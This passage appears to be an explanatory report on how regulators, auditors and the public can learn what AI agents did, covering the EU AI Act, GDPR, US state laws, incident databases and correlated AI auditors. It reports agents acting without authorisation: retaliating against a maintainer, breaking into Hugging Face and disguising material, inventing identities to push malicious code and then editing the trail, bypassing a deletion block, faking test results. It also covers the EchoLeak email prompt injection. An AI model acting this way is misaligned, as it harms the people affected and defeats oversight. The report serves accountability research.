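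Regulators can demand the logs from the provider, but the people affected can't. They may have an indirect route through public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, whose position the Digital Omnibus strengthened. These bodies can ask the regulator for documentation they need, and the regulator must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary. For example, a job applicant who suspects discrimination could complain to an equality authority, which might then obtain records the applicant would never see.

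The Act also divides responsibility for human oversight between the two companies. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-trust it, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each action or sets a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Both companies could therefore comply while reviewers leave most hidden defects unfixed, as the participants in the coding experiment did.

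### When an agent counts as high-risk

Whether an agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends mainly on the purpose its provider intended, and acting on its own is not enough to make it high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices, and AI used as a safety component of such a product can also be high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore normally high-risk, while one that uses the same model to draft customer emails is not.

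Article 6 of the EU AI Act has an exception for Annex III systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. It never applies to systems that profile individuals. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The exception could cause problems in workflows with several agents. Suppose one agent collects CVs, another summarises them and a third ranks the applicants. The provider of the summarising agent might call its task preparatory, although an applicant could lose the job because the summary left out one qualification.

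Under Article 25, a company that uses a general-purpose agent to screen CVs becomes a provider, with a provider's duties. The original developer must give it information and technical help, unless the developer had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Firms that supply tools or components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider what information and access they will give, except for some open-source tools. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of both duties punishable by fines. These enforceable duties could matter more to an investigator than a longer retention period, because they give the company at the end of the supply chain a legal basis for demanding information from its suppliers.

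The Omnibus also mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of technologies that assessment bodies use to describe what they are qualified to assess. Being on that list doesn't make agents high-risk.

None of the duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then become subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing the model inside an agent is a significant change. If it isn't, a company could replace the model in an old agent and still keep the agent exempt from these duties for years.

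### The right to an explanation

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, anyone can already ask a company what personal data it holds about them, where the data came from and who received it. If software alone made a decision about them with legal or similarly serious effects, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company normally has one month to answer and can extend this by two more.

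In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what people must be told about automated decisions that affect them. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. The court held that the customer could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it. It might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's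 interest in an explanation.

This standard is demanding for a language model because the court asked for the principles *actually* applied, and an agent's written reasons may not be the ones that drove its decision. The court's suggestion about different data is more practical, because a company can test the effect of changing the data without understanding the model's internal computation. Suppose an agent refuses a loan to an applicant with a recorded debt. The company could rerun the case 100 times with the debt and 100 times without it. If the agent refused 90 times with the debt and 20 times without it, the debt probably mattered. Repetition is necessary because results vary between runs. The test works only if the company still has the original data, instructions and model.

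Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most Annex III systems and applies when a deployer bases a serious adverse decision on a system's output, even if an employee made the final choice. The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right probably has little effect before then.

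People can't use a right that starts with a request if they don't know that AI was involved. The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect their rights. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists with decisions about them. This duty also starts in December 2027.

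### When several firms' agents cause the harm

Suppose a woman applies for a loan through a comparison website. The website's agent collects her financial history and confuses her with someone who has unpaid debts. A credit agency's agent turns this history into a poor score, and a bank's agent rejects her.

She can start with the bank. Once the AI Act's rules apply, the bank will have to explain what part the score played in its decision, because assessing creditworthiness is an Annex III use. But the bank may know only the score. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. She can therefore ask the credit agency to explain the score, and the agency has to give her any available information about where the data came from. That information leads her to the website, where the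 mistake happened.

If she learns of each firm only from the previous firm's answer, she has to write to them one at a time. That takes three months if each firm takes the standard month to answer, and nine if each uses the full extension. The AI Act's minimum retention period is six months, so the third firm could have deleted its logs by the time her request arrives. The website may not have had to keep any logs, because an agent that collects financial histories is not necessarily high-risk under the Act. She would do better to write to all three firms at once, if she knows who they are.

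Jenkins and colleagues describe the underlying problem this way: the law attaches duties to particular roles, and those duties don't map neatly onto a whole workflow. They call for research on models that identify each participant's role, what it controls, what evidence would show its contribution to an incident, and when a duty to monitor or compensate passes from one participant to another. The GDPR contains part of such a model. A company that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller and must answer requests. A platform that only processes the data on the controller's behalf must help it do so. If several firms share responsibility for harm from the same processing, each is liable for all the damage and can recover a share from the others. The woman would then not have to prove how much each agent contributed. But the three firms might argue that each ran its own processing,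 and a firm escapes liability if it proves it was in no way responsible.

In the United Kingdom, large developers can use contracts to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. The Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised this freedom. Australia is still considering its rules. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that a government review raised possible criminal-law changes for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct. A parliamentary committee then made more than 40 recommendations on AI in November 2026, but none is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

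### What frontier developers must publish

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When these developers release a new model, they must publish a report that includes summaries of their risk assessments. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

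Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger, developers must report to a suitable authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the public will get anonymized annual summaries starting in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar publication duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

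Both laws focus on models and extreme risks, so an agent could cause considerable harm without triggering a report. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system, and the public learned of it only in September, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Under California's definition, a breach without deaths or injuries would be reportable only if it caused harm from a catastrophic risk, or if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased such a risk. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. The Australian government has since accepted a recommendation that officials consider reporting deadlines for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, but this creates no new duty, according to EconoTimes'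 *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

### Privacy and the cost of redaction

The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A complete agent log can easily conflict with this, since it copies customers' details from the database to a second place where more people may read them. But the GDPR also requires companies to show that they complied, which is difficult without records.

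How much an auditor loses depends on what the company removes. Suppose the company with the email agent has repaired its log to include the approval and the request to the outside service. The auditor wants to check the company's three rules and the customer's complaint.

| What remains in the log | Requested all fields? | Employee approved? | Name sent to outside service? | Email disclosed a private detail? |
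|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Yes, can check | Yes, can check | Yes, can check | Can judge from the text |
| Private data replaced by labels such as "name" or "diagnosis" | Yes, can check | Yes, can check | Yes, if the labels are right | Partly |
| Only times, tools, approvals and type of recipient | Cannot be decided | Yes, can check | Cannot be decided | Cannot be decided |

Replacing private data in the log with labels removes little that an auditor needs, because checking a rule against sending names requires knowing whether the request contained a name, not whose it was. But this method relies on software to recognise private data. If the software misses a name written in an unusual way, the log exposes the customer and makes it look as though the agent complied.

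Redaction can also interfere with protection against tampering. If the company deletes a customer's name from a hash-chained entry, the entry no longer matches its hash, just as if a manager had falsified it. The company can avoid this by storing the email's text separately and putting only the text's hash in the chain, so that deleting the text doesn't break the chain. An auditor could no longer read the company's copy, but if the recipient still had the email, the auditor could check whether its text was identical by comparing its hash with the one in the chain.

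Short retention mainly makes auditors miss rare violations. Suppose an agent sends ten emails a day and one in a thousand breaks a rule. After six months there are about 1,800 emails, and the chance that they include at least one violation is about 84%. If the company keeps only 30 days of emails, there are 300 and the chance falls to 26%, so even a careful auditor would usually have no violation to find.

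Jenkins and colleagues propose different retention rules for routine data and evidence for regulators, with each reader given access only to the records they need. They would judge the system by whether customers, regulators and courts can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. For the email agent, this might mean deleting most texts after a month, keeping approvals for longer, and preserving the full record of a run as soon as someone complains. But many people complain late or never learn that they have a reason to, so the relevant texts may be deleted before anyone complains.

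### The customer email under each law

Suppose the company is in the EU, and the agent sent one customer's private details to somebody else.

| Law | What it makes available |
|---|---|
| AI Act logging and Article 86 | Nothing, because drafting customer emails is not a high-risk use |
| GDPR, customer's access request | The customer's data, its source, who received it, and when and why the company consulted it |
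| GDPR, breach rules | An internal record of the breach; a report to the regulator within 72 hours unless harm is unlikely; a notice to the customer if the risk is high |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The model developer's general safety documents, but nothing about this email |

The access request helps most, but only the customer whose details were sent out can use it to ask about those details. The recipient can ask only about their own data. The customer also has no general right to the whole log. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), a 2023 case about a bank's records of who had looked at a customer's account, the Court of Justice held that the customer could learn the dates and purposes of the searches. The customer could learn the employees' names only if this was essential for exercising the customer's rights, and the court had to take the employees' rights into account. The customer in the email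 case could therefore probably find out that the agent opened their record at 09:02, and why, but not necessarily who approved the email.

A data protection authority can demand more, including the approval log. If that log has no field for approvals, an auditor must write "cannot be decided", but the gap may still count against the company. The Court of Justice ruled in another 2023 case, C-340/21, that a controller must prove that its security measures were appropriate. A company that relies on employees' approval to keep private details out of its emails would have to show that someone gave that approval.

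## What the public can find out together

Data protection law lets a customer ask what the email agent did with their own details, but not whether it did the same to other customers. To learn that, customers have to compare what they each found. This collective scrutiny can reveal patterns that no one could see from their own evidence alone.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh wrote about the episode but could not tell from the outside whether somebody had ordered the agent to retaliate. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. If those instructions are the real ones,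 they and Shambaugh's account together suggest that the agent escalated the dispute on its own.

### How fragments add up

Some harms can't be seen in any single case. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI recruiting agent whose bias might become apparent only across many companies and applicants.

Suppose such an agent invites 50% of applicants from one group to an interview, but only 30% from another. A rejected applicant can't infer anything from one rejection. If n people from each group share their results, chance alone typically shifts the measured gap by about

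√(0.5 × 0.5/n + 0.3 × 0.7/n)

With 10 people from each group, the standard error of the gap is 21 percentage points, about as large as the 20-point gap. With 200 from each group, it is less than 5 points, so the gap is easy to distinguish from chance. But successful applicants have to report their results too, because nobody can calculate either group's rate from rejections alone.

Pooling therefore needs several things:

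- a common identifier, so that people know their reports concern the same agent
- a place to report
- protection for people who test agents
- someone able to analyse the results

### Three measures and their adoption

Chan and colleagues proposed three measures that would supply much of this. The first is an agent identifier, which lets other parties know that they are dealing with an agent and, ideally, which one. It could point to a card naming the agent's developer and deployer. If several people reported the same agent for a financial scam, a regulator could look up the deployer and ask it to shut the agent down. The second is real-time monitoring, in which software flags or stops suspicious actions as they happen. The third is activity logs, which deployers and the providers of agents' tools would keep.

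Developers have been slow to adopt identifiers. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Six agents presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers, and 21 had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were AI.

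A published identifier also helps only if the agent uses it. Perplexity, which makes a search engine and an AI browser, publishes identifiers for its software. But the network company Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers using generic identifiers to get around blocks. Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites, so it could recognise a pattern that a single site's owner might have missed.

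It is harder to say how far developers have adopted the other two measures, because companies can monitor and log agents without telling anyone. Twelve of the thirty products either gave customers no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a limit. Even when a product shows users a trace of their own agent's actions, the public can't see it.

Companies may also delete logs before enough cases accumulate to show a pattern. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some business customers could arrange for nothing to be stored. In the recruitment example, the relevant logs could be deleted before 200 applicants had compared their results.

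### What developers disclose about their agents

Outsiders can also start from what developers publish. For each of the thirty agents, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information, eight of them about safety and testing. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56%. The share was 66% for agents that automate business processes and 44% for chat products. The missing information matters in cases like the customer email, because the people affected by a business agent often don't use it and can't inspect it themselves.

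Claude Code had information for all eight safety entries, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it for only one each. Four of the 30 products had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 products, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

An empty entry doesn't prove that a company skipped a test, because the researchers used only public information and did not test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. The index is almost a year old and leaves out agents that companies use only internally. Still, outsiders could not have compared the safety of these products from what their developers had published, and the publication laws in California and New York mostly concern models.

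### Incident databases

Incident databases give people a place to report, but most of their entries come from the news. The OECD's database, for example, collects news reports automatically. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage at a company that makes rental software. The summary attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. A reader would need the agent's instructions, permissions and tool calls to check this explanation, but Ezell and colleagues found that such databases don't contain them.

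The counts are also easy to misread. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, including 11 on agents and cybersecurity. At least a dozen entries concerned Kosovo, because Atherton chose to work backwards through local reporting there. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched and do not measure how often harm occurred.

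Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to avoid relying on news by searching X for screenshots and shared transcripts in which an AI system appeared to deceive its user or act against instructions. They collected about 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026. One language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A second model scored the rest from 0 to 9 for evidence of such behaviour, and 895 posts scored at least 5. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents.

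The posts had no common identifier, so they had to be merged by comparing their wording, the product involved and the date. On a sample of 52 posts, the scoring model agreed with the human reviewers' consensus slightly better than the two reviewers agreed with each other. But screenshots can be fake, and 516 of the 698 incidents received the lowest qualifying score, which allowed for partial evidence or doubts about credibility.

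The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts on the subject rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about misbehaving AI doesn't explain the whole increase. The rest could reflect worse behaviour, wider use of agents, or more people posting good evidence. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June. But the researchers had already counted 319 in the month to 12 March, so either the methods differ or the number fell in between.

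These collections are better at showing that something happens than how often. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found agents in ordinary use that got around a block on deleting files or invented test results, behaviour that researchers had mostly seen in experiments. A short list of well-documented cases can serve the same purpose. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by the research nonprofit METR, has 44 cases, each scored for how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it tried to conceal. The agent did both in 25 of them.

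### Tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers can look for flaws before an incident happens. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw, later called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

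Ezell and colleagues could not work out the cause from public information. Copilot might have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's request, or it might have recognised that they came from an outsider and followed them anyway. These errors may need different fixes. To determine which error occurred and whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, an investigator would need the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and a record of what Microsoft changed.

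Testing also carries legal risk. Someone who probes an agent without permission may break its terms of use and, if they reach other people's data, computer-crime law. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. But a company can still sue the researcher or close their account. The policy also concerns security flaws, so it offers little protection to someone who tests whether a recruitment agent discriminates. Eighteen of the thirty products in the index had a programme that invited reports of security flaws.

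### Journalists and public registers

Journalists can get facts from people who would not publish them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, Reuters was the first to report that another company, Modal Labs, was also involved. Forlini (2026) confirmed this for Fortune in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face then clarified that the agent had used a Modal customer's unsecured software and had not compromised Modal's own systems. OpenAI identified a software product that Hugging Face's report had left unnamed. None of the companies had published the whole story, but Forlini could compare all these accounts.

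But reporters can't compel anyone to answer. Scientific American asked to interview staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute about agents that had misbehaved during its work, and the institute declined.

Public registers of government AI systems would help people find out which agents are in use, which they need to know before they can compare their experiences. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require public authorities to register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database, part of which will be closed to the public. A benefits claimant could learn from an entry that an agent helps to assess claims, but not how it handled their own.

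### Evidence on the receiving end

An agent that acts on someone else's computers leaves evidence with that person or company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible, and OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement five days later.

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline covering about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes it at length. Hugging Face had recovered some of the agent's logs from an outside computer the agent had used. Its staff decoded most of the material the agent had disguised and matched the actions with Hugging Face's own logs. The matching was important because the agent fully controlled the outside computer and could have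 altered the logs there.

Hugging Face used language models for much of the reading, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

Hugging Face determined from the combined logs that the only customer content the agent had opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with a security test. It inferred that the agent had been trying to steal the test's solutions. The logs also contained evidence of some caution. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune that the agent had sent every destructive command to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result.

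But Hugging Face could reconstruct only the actions it had recovered, and its logs could not record what happened inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's timeline refers to a single agent, but Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* reports that outside investigators later found hundreds.

OpenAI had more of the evidence but did not at first connect the intrusion to its own agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were responsible, because the credentials happened to serve as a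 common identifier.

Most people affected by an agent's actions have no security team, but they may still notice that something is wrong. AISI, a UK institute, catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions by agents. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, according to Scientific American. A maintainer who keeps copies of the original messages therefore has evidence that may no longer be on the public page.

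Establishing the facts also doesn't ensure that anyone is held accountable. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One reader replied that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, because the incident looked more like recklessness.

### Confidential facts and expert audits

These cases support the objection to relying on public transparency that many of the most important facts are confidential and often need an expert to interpret them. The EchoLeak researchers could demonstrate the flaw, but outsiders could not establish its cause. Hugging Face needed specialists, its own private logs and a capable model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, far more than any public collection contains. Companies can't simply publish all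 these logs either, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, if agents do much of a person's business, information about the agents is almost the same as information about the person.

Outsiders usually can't find the cause of an incident, as the objection says, but confidential expert audits wouldn't necessarily be enough, because somebody has to check the auditors. Ezell and colleagues argue that when developers keep incident reports to themselves, outsiders can't analyse them or hold the developers accountable. Developers may also use poor methods and have little incentive to share what they find. OpenAI's staff had expertise and access in July, yet they needed information from Hugging Face to understand what their own agents had done.

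Public reports can even help to estimate how much an audit missed. Suppose an auditor finds 40 cases in which a company's agent broke a rule, and members of the public independently report 30. If 12 cases are on both lists, the auditor found 40% of the public's cases. If the auditor also found 40% of all cases, the total is about

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

and the audit missed about 60. With only three cases on both lists, the estimate would be 400. The true total is probably higher than such estimates, because conspicuous cases are more likely to be on both lists. The method also requires the auditor to disclose enough about each case for someone to match it with a public report.

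That doesn't require publishing complete logs. Chan and colleagues suggest varying how much detail people can see and how many records they can open. For the email agent, the company could publish the number of emails that broke each rule, let researchers search logs with customers' names removed, and give identifiable records only to an investigator who shows a need for them. Someone who received a careless email could then learn how many others broke the same rule.

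## What makes an auditor independent

Outsiders gain little from an expert audit of confidential facts if the auditor has reasons to keep quiet. Professional codes address this with rules about money and relationships. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' code of ethics (IESBA, 2025) requires that "a firm performing an audit engagement shall be independent". The firm must be free of influences that compromise its judgement and avoid circumstances that would make a reasonable, informed outsider doubt its objectivity. The code's rules cover matters such as fees, gifts, loans, shares in the client, family ties and long service on the same client's audit.

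Ghanem and Al-Bander criticise this kind of test for having only two possible results. That is slightly unfair, because accountants have to weigh how serious each threat to their independence is and reduce it to an acceptable level. But the result is still a yes or a no, and the code's detailed rules don't cover accountants who use the same AI model as their client.

This matters when an AI agent does part of the auditing. Suppose an accountant with no ties to the company in the email case uses an agent to check the email agent's work. The accountant passes the test, but the auditing agent may run on the company's own computers, follow instructions hidden in an email it reads, or use the same model as the email agent and miss the same mistakes.

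Ghanem and Al-Bander find similar gaps in rules written for AI. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of an independent auditor covers only who controls the auditor. UK government guidance from September 2026 recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't specify how independent they should be.

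### Three grades

Besides the evidence grade, which depends on who could have altered the records, Ghanem and Al-Bander give each audit two grades that describe the auditor:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model and version, tools, safeguards and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but with a different version of the model |
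| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud provider |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access | No AI component; the auditor also uses fixed checks that anyone can rerun, and gets the data by a separate route |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. If either side won't disclose which model and tools it uses, the grade for shared components can't be higher than 1.

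Here is how three possible auditors of the email agent would score:

| Auditor | Control | Shared components | Evidence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's internal audit team, using a second agent with the same model and the company's own log | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An outside firm that the company pays, using another vendor's model and tools and a signed log with an outside witness | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
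| An auditor appointed by the data protection authority, using another vendor's model and tools but only the company's editable log | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The authority's auditor has the least reason to please the company but scores lower than the firm the company pays, because the company could have rewritten the log before handing it over. The internal team could easily raise its overall grade to 1 by having staff repeat the decisive checks by hand, since they would then share no AI components with the agent. The team's reporting line and the editable log would keep the grade from rising further.

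### When two reviewers miss the same fault

The grade for shared components depends on a piece of probability. Suppose the email agent checks its own drafts for private details and misses 20% of them, and the auditor's AI also misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the details. If they tend to miss the same ones, the figure is higher. With p_A and p_B for the two miss rates and ρ (rho) for the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss a fault is

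p_A·p_B + ρ·√(p_A(1 − p_A)·p_B(1 − p_B))

With both rates at 0.2, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

| Correlation | Probability that both miss a fault | Share of the agent's misses that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.20 | None |

The auditor is equally accurate in all three rows. If the agent and the auditor have the same miss rate p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the auditor catches a share (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of what the agent missed. When the correlation is perfect, the auditor catches none of what the agent missed.

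Adding more auditors of the same kind soon stops helping. Pollsters have a similar problem, since nine members of one family tell them less about the country than nine strangers do. Their formula for the effective number of independent opinions among n correlated ones is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine auditors with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 count as 9/5 = 1.8 independent auditors. However many more the company adds, the total never exceeds 1/ρ = 2.

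### Nine AI judges

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine AI judges carried roughly two independent votes, but they did not re-examine how its author had calculated it. The source is Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven model families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives

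9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

The figure was 2.35 on a second collection of language puzzles, 2.48 on a third, and 1.99 when the judges had to choose the better of two answers.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% expected if they were independent. A report that nine AI reviewers unanimously cleared the email agent would therefore be much weaker evidence than it seems.

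Ambiguity in the puzzles seems to explain only a little of the models' low effective number of votes. The models could have shared a reasonable reading that most people didn't, but they still had just 2.67 effective votes on the puzzles where at least 80% of people agreed. Panels of ten people had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, although people had an advantage because their majority defined the right answer.

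The figure is sound for what Kohli measured, but the judges sorted sentences rather than auditing agents, and they included older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ghanem and Al-Bander themselves call using it for audits "indicative, not established".

### Choosing a different vendor

Using another company's model to audit the agent would have helped little in Kohli's panel. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between two models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of independent judges fell to 1.93, because the best judges struggled with the same hard puzzles.

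*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models on the same true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. This is because roughly half of the shared errors came from the term p_A·p_B in the formula for two reviewers, which depends on how often each model is wrong and not on whether they have the same developer. A company that replaces an accurate auditor with a less accurate one from another vendor may therefore miss more errors.

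Other results also suggest that a new vendor is not enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by Jev, a different kind of AI judge. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to judge a much smaller model's work very accurately. But when it judged a large model's answers, it chose correctly 54.6% of the time, compared with 54.4% when the large model judged itself. The three grades don't account for the auditor's ability, so an auditor could share nothing with the agent and still be too weak to find its mistakes.

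### Can an AI be an auditor at all?

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues against having one language model judge another, because both produce the same kind of judgement and using one to justify the other is circular. On this view, neither a better model nor better calibration can help.

A second opinion from an AI agent is useful if its errors differ enough from those of the first, and researchers can measure whether they do. Some object that the auditing agent would itself need auditing, but that reasoning would also stop one accountant from checking another's work. The objection is stronger when a company has to show that its auditing agent is reliable. Approval from another agent wouldn't show this, because that agent's reliability would need support too, so at some point the company has to test its auditing agent on cases where the right answer is already known.

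Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute. An auditor could ask two AI reviewers separately about the claims "the email revealed a diagnosis" and "the email did not reveal a diagnosis". A reviewer that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and the auditor can tell this without knowing which claim is false. If both reviewers accept both claims, they must share an error. Across three sets of questions, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false, and this check alone could prove an error rate of 2% to 11%. The check misses the shared error when both reviewers accept the false claim and reject the true one.

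Even an AI auditor that isn't independent can read every run instead of a sample, which helps it find rare violations. Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI systems gather evidence and suggest findings in any audit, but the audit opinion would have to come from a named person with the authority to withhold it.

### The 5.9% figure

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how much a conventional internal audit would find. In their example, a company's audit team checks an agent's work using a second agent with the same model and logs that the provider controls. The audit finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed and that these logs could show.

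The figure comes from a model with three inputs:

- Each agent misses 10% of faults.
- 90% of those misses have a cause that both agents share. The paper calls this the common-mode share, and it implies a correlation of about 0.89.
- The audit team reports 60% of what the second agent finds.

Out of 1,000 faults that the first agent missed, the second agent then catches about 99, because (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.89) ≈ 9.9%, and the team reports 60% of those, or about 59.

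Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the shares of 90% and 60% and did not observe any audits. When they vary the common-mode share from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reporting probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the audit surfaces between 2.0% and 15.7% of the faults. Kohli's data suggest that the figure could be higher still. If the two agents' errors had a correlation of 0.44, as those of Kohli's same-family judges did, the audit would surface about 30% of the faults. But those judges were different models from one developer, and two copies of the same model probably share more mistakes.

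The model also leaves out the audit team's own checking, so the 5.9% measures what a second agent adds, not the value of internal auditors. It doesn't account for false alarms either, even though an auditor could find every fault by flagging every email.

The audit misses every fault in two further categories: an operator rewriting the log, and the two agents secretly cooperating to hide a fault. This follows from the assumption that nobody can detect either without a record that reveals tampering, so it holds whatever percentages are chosen.

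### Should the lowest grade decide?

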